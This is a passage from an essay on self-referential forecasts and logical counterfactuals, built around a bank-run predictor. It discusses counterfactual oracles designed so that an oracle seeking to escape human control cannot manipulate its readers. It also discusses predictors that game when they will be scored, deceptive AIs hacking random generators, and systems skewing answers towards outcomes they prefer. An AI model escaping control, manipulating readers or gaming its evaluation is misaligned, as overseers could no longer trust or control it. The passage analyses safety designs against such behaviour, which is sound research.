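A commenter on Taylor's post argues that this could make an agent fail the banknote test. Suppose an agent has chosen between two paths many times, and the left path has always paid $10 and the right path $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine that it runs a program that would go right despite this record. Worlds that produce such an odd program may be odd in other ways, and perhaps in most of them the right path pays $100. The agent might then go right. Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger, that a program built to pick the best option picks the worse one, and that it is easier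 to believe the agent isn't that kind of program. The commenter then found her approach more plausible but still expected it to fail in this way.

The copy test depends on where the different program came from. If the company that sells F had written another program, the agency would have bought that program too, and the risk would be 0.10. If a technician had replaced F only at the bank, the agency would still have F, and the risk would be 0.18. Taylor says the theory isn't well worked out, and it doesn't yet include a rule for choosing the replacement. Leong faces the same choice. One way he suggests to make "F returns a blank" consistent is to replace F with another function that does return a blank and resembles F in ways he leaves "as of yet unstated".

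### How the proposals compare

None of these proposals passes all three tests, and Fornasiere and colleagues still called the problem open in March 2026. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that if no satisfactory theory exists, an AI system could work out which theory people would have wanted given more time to think. But people would need to trust the system to make that decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that decision theory was advanced enough even for that.

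| Proposal | Avoids explosion? | Does $10 beat $5? | What happens to the agency's copy of F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning a logical inductor | Yes, until someone works out F's output | Not always; exploration helps in simple cases | It goes blank if its output is known to match F's |
| Training on suppositions | Yes | Probably not always | The training record doesn't settle it |
| Erasing knowledge | Yes, if the erasure leaves several outputs possible | Yes | It depends on which facts one remembers |
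| Counterfactual nonrealism | Yes, until someone works out F's output | Only with a safeguard such as the chicken rule | It depends on what the reasoner can still infer |
| Policy-dependent source code | Yes | Disputed | It depends on why the bank had a different program |

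## Making the output depend on a random event

The bank's engineers can empty the screen on randomly chosen Mondays and count the runs. This lets them find out how depositors react to an empty screen without deciding what it would mean for F itself to return a blank. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a forecasting AI designed around random blanks of this kind.

They call the system an oracle. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward if it escapes human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead readers to let it out. Such an oracle would give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove the danger, but the oracle would then have no reason to give useful answers.

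### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads:

1. The oracle receives a question and gives its answer.
2. With a small probability e, a random event triggers an erasure, which replaces the answer with a blank before anyone reads it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
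4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system keeps a hidden record of the answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The design works only if, after an erasure, the outcome doesn't depend on the answer. For the bank, with the data held fixed, this means that

P(run | erased, answer = a) = P(run | erased) for every a.

If the risk with an empty screen is 0.10, an answer of *a* has an expected Brier loss of (*a* − 0.10)² + 0.09, which is lowest at *a* = 0.10. An answer of 0 scored best when the depositors could read it, because it calmed them. When the screen is empty, it can't calm them, so it scores worse than an answer of 0.10.

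*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two linked copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the oracle's reward comes from the other, so the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing its readers.

The automatic system must also be able to find out what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs.

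They tried the design on 26 invented companies. If the oracle's forecast was erased, the company earned a fixed profit. If the forecast was published, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle, a small neural network, learned only from the erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing this forecast raises the profit to 7.8.

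In a later toy model, Armstrong had an oracle predict a number that depended partly on its own published prediction, which could be anything from −5 to 5. On each turn, there was a 1 in 10 chance that the answer was erased and 0 was published instead. When 0 was published, the outcome averaged 1. The oracle answered with the average outcome of the erased turns so far, and it soon settled on 1.

Armstrong also tried the same averaging without erasures. In 69.3 percent of 1,000 runs, the predictions settled on 4, where the outcomes varied so widely that the average squared error was 16. In the rest, they got stuck at −5, the lowest prediction allowed. Another oracle searched 101 possible predictions for the one with the smallest error and chose 2.5, which Armstrong had added to represent hacking the scoring system or tricking a human. Publishing 2.5 could not lower the counterfactual oracle's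 error, because the published number was always 0 on the turns that counted.

The replacement for an erased answer also affects what the oracle learns. In this model, the oracle learned what happens after people see a 0. If the bank's screen showed 0 after an erasure instead of going blank, the 0 would reassure depositors, and F would learn that the risk was 0.05 rather than 0.10.

### A thousand Mondays

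Suppose the bank's data are the same as last Monday's for 1,000 weeks, so F returns 0.25 every time. Each Monday an engineer tosses a coin weighted to land heads one time in ten, and disconnects the screen if it lands heads. The screen is blank in about 100 weeks, and about 10 of those have a run. It shows 0.25 in the other 900, and about 225 of those have a run.

The probability of a run, given heads, is

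P(run | heads) = P(run and heads) / P(heads) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10.

This is defined whenever e is above 0. The probability of a run given that F returns nothing is still 0/0, because F returns 0.25 in all 1,000 weeks.

The coin is also unconnected to the bank's cash, so learning that it landed heads gives no information about the bank. The two engineers who disagreed about how often sabotage causes a blank can now agree that the probability of a blank is 0.10, because the coin causes nearly every blank. With so few blank weeks, the count could easily be 6 or 14 instead of 10, and rarer erasures would make the estimate worse.

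The manager now has a figure for the register intervention. On each blank Monday, the computer in the basement still computed 0.25, and the coin changed only what the depositors saw. The coin did not affect the rating agency's copy of F. If the agency is sending that copy's forecast to its clients, about 18 of the 100 blank weeks will have a run.

If the engineers instead train a new predictor by Armstrong and O'Rourke's method, it will learn to return 0.10, which stops being accurate once the depositors read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) gives this as a reason not to ask such questions at all.

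### Coins inside the program

The engineers could also write the coin toss into the program. The new program, C, takes the bank's data and the result of the toss as input. It returns what F would if the toss is tails, and a blank if it is heads.

"C returned a blank" can now be true, and someone who doesn't know how the coin landed can condition on it. But C's output on Monday's data and tails is still a logical fact, so once the coin has landed tails, supposing that C returned a blank on that input is as contradictory as it was for F. Putting the coin inside the program lets us ask about a different input, which differs only in the coin flip and not in anything related to the bank.

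If the agency runs C too, the result depends on whose coin its machine uses:

| Arrangement | Agency's output when the bank's screen goes blank | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bank has a coin | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Each machine has its own coin | 0.25 nine times in ten, otherwise blank | 0.172 |
| Both machines use the same coin | blank | 0.10 |

The shared coin gives the same figure as an algorithm intervention, without contradiction. But the trader can still work out with pencil and paper that C returns 0.25 on tails.

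Separate coins can also break Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition. Suppose again that both machines forecast the risk with an empty screen, and the agency passes its copy's answer, a, to its clients. If that copy always gave an answer, the risk with the bank's screen blank would be 0.08 + 0.4a. With separate coins the copy is silent one time in ten, so the risk is

0.9 × (0.08 + 0.4a) + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.082 + 0.36a.

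An accurate answer is then about 0.128. But answering 0 lowers the risk to 0.082 and gives a lower expected Brier loss, so there is again an incentive to influence the outcome. With a shared coin, the risk after an erasure is 0.10 whatever the two machines would have answered.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle could foresee this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

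### Erasure as ordinary training

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a program makes a prediction, and the training process compares it with the correct answer, called the label, and adjusts the program. On Dai's account, an erasure just means selecting the current question for training. The prediction has to stay in protected storage until the label exists, so that it can't affect the label. Training also has to continue as long as people use the system, because the world may change.

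Paul Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* why the selection has to be random. The system answers each question before anyone decides whether to train on it. If the system can't predict that decision, it can't give good answers only to the questions that will be selected for training. So if it does well on the selected questions, it should do equally well on the rest.

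Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke go too far in calling the design safe. For example, if an oracle predicts that a hostile group will take control of its labels, it might give the answers this group would reward. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objects that the labels come from a physical system, which the oracle could in principle affect. Dai first thought that comparing a stored answer with an independent label made this risk small. He later concluded that training would have to produce a system that ignores any influence it has on the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

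*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses to choose its answer. The bank would never lose a forecast, but the engineers would also never observe a Monday without one, so the answer would be only as accurate as the model's prediction of how depositors react to a missing forecast.

### What counts as random

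Suppose the engineers replace the coin with a hash function, a formula that turns a file into a random-looking number. They blank the screen whenever the hash of the bank's data ends in 7, which happens for about one file in ten. On Monday the hash ends in 3.

The hash of a given file is a logical fact, just as F's output is, so "If the hash of Monday's data had ended in 7" is also a logical counterfactual. If the hash doesn't end in 7, the supposition is contradictory, and anyone who has computed the hash must again divide zero by zero to condition on it.

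They can still learn from the hash. Across 1,000 files with small differences, it blanks the screen about 100 times, and its last digit is unrelated to the bank's health. The number of runs is about the same as with the coin. Someone who hasn't computed Monday's hash can also assign a probability of one in ten to a blank screen.

But F might compute the hash. On a Monday when it ends in 3, F could then predict that nobody will score its answer. Christiano's guarantee would no longer hold, because F could be accurate when the hash ends in 7 and output anything in other weeks. The engineers can prevent this by adding a long secret number to the file before hashing it. Everything is still deterministic, but F can't compute the hash without the secret number, and the engineers' choice of number is an empirical fact.

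Deterministic physics isn't an obstacle to Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. In classical physics, the speed and angle of a coin toss determine how it lands, but these are empirical facts, so supposing that the coin landed heads doesn't contradict arithmetic. The small variations in deployed language models would be a worse source of randomness than a coin, since they can depend on server load, which may be connected with trouble at the bank.

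Genuine randomness matters more if the predictor, or some other system, might predict or control the coin. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a quantum random number generator. People would commit to ignoring the predictor's answer if the generator produced a certain number, then ask the predictor to forecast a world in which it did. The commitment gives people in that world a reason to ignore a powerful predictor, which would otherwise be strange behavior.

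The predictor also has to believe the number is random. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this, because the predictor might suspect a deceptive AI had hacked the generator. The suspicion grows as erasures become rarer. Suppose the predictor thinks there is one chance in a million that a hacker has forced the generator to produce the "ignore" number. If that number normally comes up one time in ten, the hacker accounts for only about one in 100,000 of its appearances. If it normally comes up one time in a million, the hacker accounts for about half of them, so the forecast is largely about a world with a hacker in it.

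### A blank on purpose

The most serious objection to all these designs is that they show what happens when the output is blank at random, and the world may react differently to a blank with another cause.

Suppose the bank posts a notice whenever the coin has blanked the screen. Depositors who read the notice aren't worried, and the risk is 0.10. Without a notice, they would suspect the manager of hiding something, and the risk would be 0.40. The manager wants to know whether to unplug the screen for good. In nineteen years of coin tosses, every blank screen came with a notice, so he would wrongly conclude from them that unplugging it is safe. Once he unplugged it, there would be no notice, and the risk would be 0.40.

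He could have avoided this mistake by posting no notices. A random blank and a deliberate one would then have looked the same to the depositors, and he would have measured 0.40 using the coin. But this doesn't work if people can tell why the screen is blank, or if they predict what the manager or the program will do.

Agents that learn by exploration have the same problem, which is why one of them missed the bigger reward for being predicted to take the $5 note. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives another example, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that uses a logical inductor plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict its move and copy it. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating,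 except when it defects at random to explore. The opponent can't predict these random defections, so it cooperates on those rounds and the agent gets more by defecting. The agent then learns to defect all the time, but the opponent comes to expect this and defects too, which removes the advantage.

### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a world that punishes random actions and rewards the same actions when the agent chooses them for good reasons. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a similar structure but no troll.

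An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the only dumb reason is that the agent's axioms (Peano arithmetic) are inconsistent. For an agent that explores, crossing at random also counts as a dumb reason.

Demski considers exploration a close relative of the chicken rule. Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an action if it proves that it won't. It could instead take any action to which it gives a probability of 0, or a probability below some small threshold, or it could occasionally take each action at random. The chicken rule lets the agent reason sensibly about actions it would otherwise rule out, and exploration gives it experience of them.

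The agent in this version faces the bridge many times. It is certain of anything it has proved, explores occasionally, follows the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10 this time, and suppose I cross.
2. I can also prove that not crossing pays 0. So if my axioms are consistent, I wouldn't cross by choice.
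3. I must therefore be exploring, or my axioms are inconsistent.
4. In either case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing pays −10, it does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent therefore crosses only when it is exploring, and the bridge blows up every time, so its experience agrees with its proof. But if its axioms are consistent and it had chosen to cross without exploring, the troll would have left the bridge alone.

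Demski also gives a version without exploration, in which the agent weighs probabilities and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. That agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because it is certain the explosion would happen rather than cautious about a small risk. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor fares just as badly. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, then find the argument one day and stop.

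### Replies to the troll

Some commenters on Demski's post think the agent is right. One of them reasons that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its axioms are consistent, which only inconsistent axioms can do, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agrees that this may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. But he thinks an agent that weighs probabilities could take a calculated risk, and he considers its certainty that the bridge would blow up circular.

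He compares it to a chess player who sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so she shouldn't try. The move looks bad to her only because she assumes that making it would show that she is a bad player.

Another commenter argues that the agent and somebody watching it should reason differently. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it deliberately step onto the bridge is right to infer that its axioms are inconsistent and to expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agrees, but says this is the problem he wanted to point out. Nobody has explained how an agent that reasons by proof can leave out inferences like the observer's. The engineer who tried to prove what a blank from F would lead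 to made the same kind of inference, from the blank back to high withdrawals.

A less logical agent might also do better. An agent that learns only from rewards, and never proves anything about itself, can keep crossing forever if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, because the troll punishes it only for exploring. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be unsafe, it may never learn to cross. Demski doesn't count this failure as a case of the same problem, because it depends on the agent's initial beliefs, whereas an agent that trusts its proofs stops crossing whatever it believed at first.

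One commenter suggests that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the argument. Demski replies that the argument is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable.

Others object that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when two options look equally good. Demski answers that the troll can change its rule to fit those details. This makes the troll look unfair, since one could invent a troll to punish any way of thinking. He accepts that the example counts against a decision theory only if its defenders would agree that the troll is punishing a bad reason for acting.

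In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes letting the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed differ from what it can prove. The estimate has to be right about any action the agent takes, but it doesn't have to agree with every proof about actions the agent only considers. Even with a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent could then expect 10 and choose to cross. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, and so does the proof that crossing is bad. The agent crosses and gets 10, and its estimate never actually conflicts with a proof.

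Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual estimates differed from its ordinary conditional probabilities would accept a set of bets certain to lose money. He therefore thinks the two should agree in every situation that actually arises, and differ only in some that don't. He describes this as a direction for research and says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that achieves it.

The first version he sketches has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent experiments only when the information seems worth the risk. In the bank's case, blanking the screen is easy to justify because it lowers the risk of a run. LawZero's hypothetical questions also cover forecasts such as 1, and testing that one is risky. If the engineers displayed a 1 on ten Mondays, they could expect eight or nine runs on the bank instead of two or three.

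## Forecasts that allow for their own publication

The bank's manager can learn from the random blanks how likely a run is in a week when nobody reads a forecast. But depositors usually read F's forecast, so he could instead ask how likely a run is once they have read the answer to that question.

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that it is better to ask for a forecast that takes into account that the asker will read it. Someone who asks "How likely is a bank run, assuming I never learn this answer?" knows that she will read the answer, which will make the assumption false. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the forecast then applies to a situation she is not in. This can happen even if she reads it in private. For example, a regulator who reads 0.10 might decide not to arrange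 an emergency loan, which makes a run more likely.

But a baseline can be useful without describing the actual world. If the risk is 0.10 with an empty screen and 0.25 with F's forecast on it, displaying the forecast adds 0.15. The manager needs both numbers to decide whether to unplug the screen. If he has already decided to leave it on and wants to know how much cash to keep in the vault, he needs only 0.25. Heitzig's objection applies to someone who uses 0.10 to decide how much cash to keep.

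### Why a correct public forecast can exist

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts of social events might never be correct, because they would need the same endless series of corrections that MacKay later described. But in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls gave a condition under which a correct forecast must exist.

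Their condition is that the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. For a single probability, the proof is short. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, r(q) is at least q when the forecast q is 0 and at most q when q is 1. Since r is continuous, r(q) must equal q for some q from 0 to 1, and that q is a correct forecast. Forecasting several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, requires a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

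A published forecast can be correct even when people react against it. If r(q) = 1 − q, high forecasts calm people and low ones alarm them, but a forecast of 0.50 is correct because r(0.50) = 0.50. Ismael's box has no such middle value because it accepts only "red" or "green".

A policy with a threshold can break the condition. Suppose a bank is in serious trouble, and the government guarantees all deposits if F prints 0.50 or more. The risk of a run is 0.10 with the guarantee and 0.90 without it, so no forecast F prints can be correct.

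In the original town, F can find the correct forecast by starting from 0.10 and correcting repeatedly. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.25, so after 16 corrections F is within 0.005 of it. F makes these corrections in memory and prints only the result. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to describe a series of published forecasts, each proved wrong, that gradually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani had to explain to him that the corrections happen before publication. A correct forecast can also exist when the corrections don't converge. If r(q) = 1 − q, a forecaster who starts from 0.10 alternates between 0.90 and 0.10 and never reaches the correct forecast, 0.50.

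### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that social prediction is difficult mainly because it is difficult to make a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that their forecaster also has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it.

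For example, suppose the depositors only half believe F, so that the risk is halfway between the 0.10 of an empty screen and the original 0.05 + 0.8q. The risk is then 0.075 + 0.4q, so the correct forecast is 0.125. If F prints 0.25, which would be correct if they fully believed it, the risk is only 0.175.

Palacio-Vera builds a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam. If many people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe him. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible, but only if people fully believe it.

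Uncertainty about the reaction causes a further problem if the forecaster wants to minimise his squared error. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that he should correct fully for the reaction if he knows it exactly, but that otherwise his best forecast is generally biased. In an invented example, F forecasts the number of customers who will withdraw their money, and the true number is 50 plus b times the forecast. On average b is 0.8, but it varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.1. A forecast of 250 is right on average, because 50 + 0.8 × 250 = 250. But a larger forecast makes the number of withdrawals more variable, so F minimises the expected squared error by forecasting 200, even though 210 customers then withdraw on average.

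The existence result may also fail in more complicated economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Several correct forecasts

A reaction function has only one fixed point if its slope always stays between −1 and 1 by a fixed margin, as the bank's does at 0.8. If people react more strongly, there may be several fixed points.

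Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be correct. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable, because a forecaster who started at 0.79 and kept correcting the forecast would end up at 0.1, while one who started at 0.81 would end up at 0.9.

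As with the suggestible depositors, the evidence doesn't favour any of these forecasts. But the choice makes a large difference to the founder, so an oracle that chooses one influences her future, even though it answers honestly. The scoring rule doesn't determine the choice either, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for 0.8. Heitzig worries that a capable system could skew any tie-breaking rule towards outcomes it prefers.

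Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a bank run. Readers react so strongly to the forecast that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, meaning that publishing any one of them makes it the actual probability of a run. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper prints 0.1 and probably fail if it prints 0.9.

### Leaving the choice to outer code

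In LawZero's design, the choice falls to the separate software that releases answers, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. They require a released answer q to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

q = Q(run | data, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q is the predictor and Q̃ the released answer, as before. In other words, q must be a fixed point according to the predictor's own estimates. The predictor only estimates the right-hand side for each q. The scaffold looks for a q that satisfies the equation and chooses if there are several.

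The scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it may prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If that harm is a bank run, it would choose 0.1 over 0.9 for the bank in the newspaper example. This choice still influences what happens, since 0.9 would have been an equally honest forecast, but anyone can read the rule and object to it. The rule is less helpful in the startup example, because the founder's success might ruin a rival and somebody has to decide whose loss counts as harm.

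If no answer satisfies the equation, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. In the town with the deposit guarantee, the closest answer is 0.50, which triggers the guarantee and lowers the risk to 0.10. The best available forecast is therefore wrong by 0.40. Withholding the forecast might be better, but that also has an effect, because the government then gives no guarantee.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

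Heitzig wants to remove the choice. His oracle's designers fix in advance a rule that determines which set of probabilities the oracle reports.

Let f(C) be the probability of a run if the screen shows the set C. If C contains only one number q, f(C) is r(q). If C is empty, the oracle has given no answer, and f(C) is 0.10.

Requiring only that f(C) belong to C, so that the outcome agrees with the report, still leaves the oracle with the same choice in the startup example, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet the requirement. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is useless because it excludes nothing.

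Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger requirement. A reader who sees a set may settle on some part of it and act on that part. The report should contain every probability that could result from this, and nothing else:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

The parts of C include C itself and the empty set. We can treat the right-hand side as an operator that turns one set into another. Adding numbers to C can add numbers to the operator's result but never remove any, because every part of the old set is also a part of the new one. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that such an operator has a smallest fixed point, a set that satisfies the equation and lies inside every other set that does. The oracle reports this set.

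For the bank, we can build the set from nothing:

1. The empty set has only one part, itself, so the operator gives {0.10}.
2. The parts of {0.10} are the empty set and {0.10}, which lead to risks of 0.10 and 0.13, so the operator gives {0.10, 0.13}.
3. The next step depends on how depositors react to a screen that shows both 0.10 and 0.13.

The bank's reaction function doesn't cover step 3, so we need two more assumptions. First, the reaction to a set always falls within the range of reactions to its individual members. Showing 0.10 and 0.13 together must then lead to a risk between 0.13 and 0.154. Second, the oracle may report only closed intervals (ranges that include their endpoints). Heitzig proves that, if r is also continuous and never decreases, the answer is the interval between the empty-screen risk and the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach from there. The bank's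 intervals grow from 0.10–0.13 to 0.10–0.154 and so on, and the final report is "between 0.10 and 0.25".

Depositors can't make this report false by reading it selectively. The risk is 0.13 if they all focus on the lower end, 0.25 if they all focus on the upper end, and 0.19 if they all take the midpoint, 0.175. An oracle that knew they would take the midpoint could predict the 0.19, but publishing that number instead would raise the risk to 0.202.

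If the report doesn't have to be an interval, it can have gaps. If depositors react only to the highest number on the screen, the smallest set contains 0.10, 0.13, 0.154 and so on, and also 0.25.

The startup example shows how much still depends on the designers. Heitzig supposes that the founder has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, and that a vague answer unsettles her and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. This violates the assumption about reactions to sets. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.40, and omits 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every fixed point, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. He calls the choice between the two "a real modelling decision", though the designers make it before anyone asks a question.

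The smallest set also depends heavily on the starting point. If the founder's chance without an answer were 0.85 instead of 0.4, and the assumptions of the interval theorem held, the oracle would report 0.85 to 0.9. So Heitzig's method needs a good estimate of what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, even though he objects to reporting that estimate as the forecast.

### Forecasts that F never prints

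To find 0.25 by repeated correction, F has to calculate r(0.10), r(0.13) and r(0.154), although it never prints 0.10, 0.13 or 0.154. Each value of r answers a self-counterfactual, such as "How likely would a run be if the screen showed 0.13?" F therefore still has to consider outputs it won't give, even when it forecasts what will happen after publication. It could check 0.25 using only r(0.25), but it would first have to find that candidate, and it would need other values of r to know whether there were other solutions. Heitzig's method requires answers to even more self-counterfactuals, because it also depends on how people would react to sets that nobody will ever display.

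These questions don't contradict any logical fact if they are about the number on the screen, but copies of F make them ambiguous again. Suppose the rating agency sends out its copy's forecast, a, and the risk is 0.05 + 0.5s + 0.3a, where s is the number on the bank's screen. If only the screen showed 0.60, the copy would still return 0.25 and the risk would be 0.425. If F itself returned 0.60, the copy would too, and the risk would be 0.53. A forecast of 0.25 is correct on either reading. With stronger reactions, there might be only one correct number for the screen for each number the copy could return, but several numbers that would be correct if both machines returned them. F's prediction of its copy's output would then determine which of those numbers F printed.

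Even without copies, F's records may not be enough to identify the reaction function. Suppose that, without any random blanks, the screen shows 0.25 on all 1,000 of the identical Mondays, and a run occurs in about 250 of those weeks. These records fit both the original reaction function and a town where nobody looks at the screen and the risk is always 0.25. F's forecast is accurate in both towns, but it causes more than half of the risk in the first and none of it in the second. If the data change from week to week, F also prints other numbers, but then it is hard to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the bank's condition.

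Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since we can observe an outcome only for the report that the oracle actually makes. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. They also require that the same process produce both future events and comparable past events, so that a predictor can apply what it has learned to new cases. For the bank, engineers could show forecasts of 0.60 to volunteers playing a game with small stakes. But volunteers with a few dollars at risk may stay calmer than depositors who could lose their savings.

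## What a trained model infers from its own output

An engineer can read F's code and see how it reaches a forecast. That is much harder with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers with known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Suppose the bank replaces F with a trained network, N. An engineer gives it Monday's data and asks, "If you were to output 0.60, how likely would a run be?" N does the same arithmetic on this text as on any other and returns a number, even if it would never print 0.60 on those data. The contradiction doesn't prevent this, because N doesn't search for a proof or divide by the probability of printing 0.60. But it isn't clear what the number represents. It could be an estimate of how depositors would react to 0.60, or of how bad the bank's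 position must be if a forecaster printed 0.60.

### Treating its own words as evidence

A network that learns from other people's forecasts can reasonably treat a forecast as evidence, because those people often had information the network lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this goes wrong when the network generated the forecast itself.

In the simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on records of his choices. The model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in the records, the model then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the true probability is one half.

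The same error can occur at the bank. Suppose that, given N's data, the bank is equally likely to be sound or short of cash. The probability of a run is 0.05 if it is sound and 0.40 if it is short. For years, an inspector who had looked in the vault wrote a daily bulletin for the bank's files. He wrote "high risk" on 90 percent of days when the bank was short of cash and on 10 percent of days when it was sound, and "low risk" on the other days. N was trained on these bulletins and now writes them, but it has no access to the vault.

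N writes "high" or "low" with equal probability. Say it writes "high" and then has to give the probability of a run. If the inspector had written "high", the bank would be short of cash with probability 0.90, and the answer would be

0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.365.

But N's word came from a random draw, not from the vault. The bank is still equally likely to be sound or short, so the right answer is

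0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.225.

If N had drawn "low" and treated that as evidence, it would have answered 0.085.

Ortega and colleagues remove the error by treating the network's own output as an intervention, do("high"), so that the word is no longer evidence about the vault but still has its effects. Suppose depositors start reading the bulletins, and the word "high" frightens them enough to add 0.10 to the risk. The right answer after N writes "high" is 0.325, which includes the effect of that fright but not the shortage of cash that the word would have indicated if the inspector had written it.

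The error can also build up. If the state of the vault lasts all week, the probability that the inspector follows one "high" with another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that treats its own "high" as the inspector's will probably repeat it the next day, and give "high" a higher probability each time it does.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert chose the best machine 60 percent of the time. A model of the expert then played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs. These six short runs illustrate the error but are too few to show how common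 it is.

The error is small if the network's input already includes the hidden facts. If N's data included the contents of the vault, its own "high" could add no information about them. The danger is greater when the data are ambiguous, or when the network's old outputs enter the next version's training data as if people had written them.

### Why more records don't help

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network to make this distinction. In the bank's case, N writes its own word, and the inspector then reveals what he would have written. Training scores N on the probability it gave to the inspector's word, but N's own word stays in the text it reads next. After N writes "high", the inspector's next word is "high" only half the time, so N learns to give "high" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.82.

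This needs an inspector who is still available, because the old bulletins, however many there are, can't distinguish between two explanations. In the bulletins, the probability of a run was 0.365 after "high" and 0.085 after "low". Those figures fit a town where the vault causes both the word and the run, in which case N's "high" leaves the risk at 0.225. They fit equally well a town where depositors secretly read the bulletins and the word itself frightens them, in which case N's "high" raises the risk to 0.365. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem and think it requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

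### LawZero's training remedy

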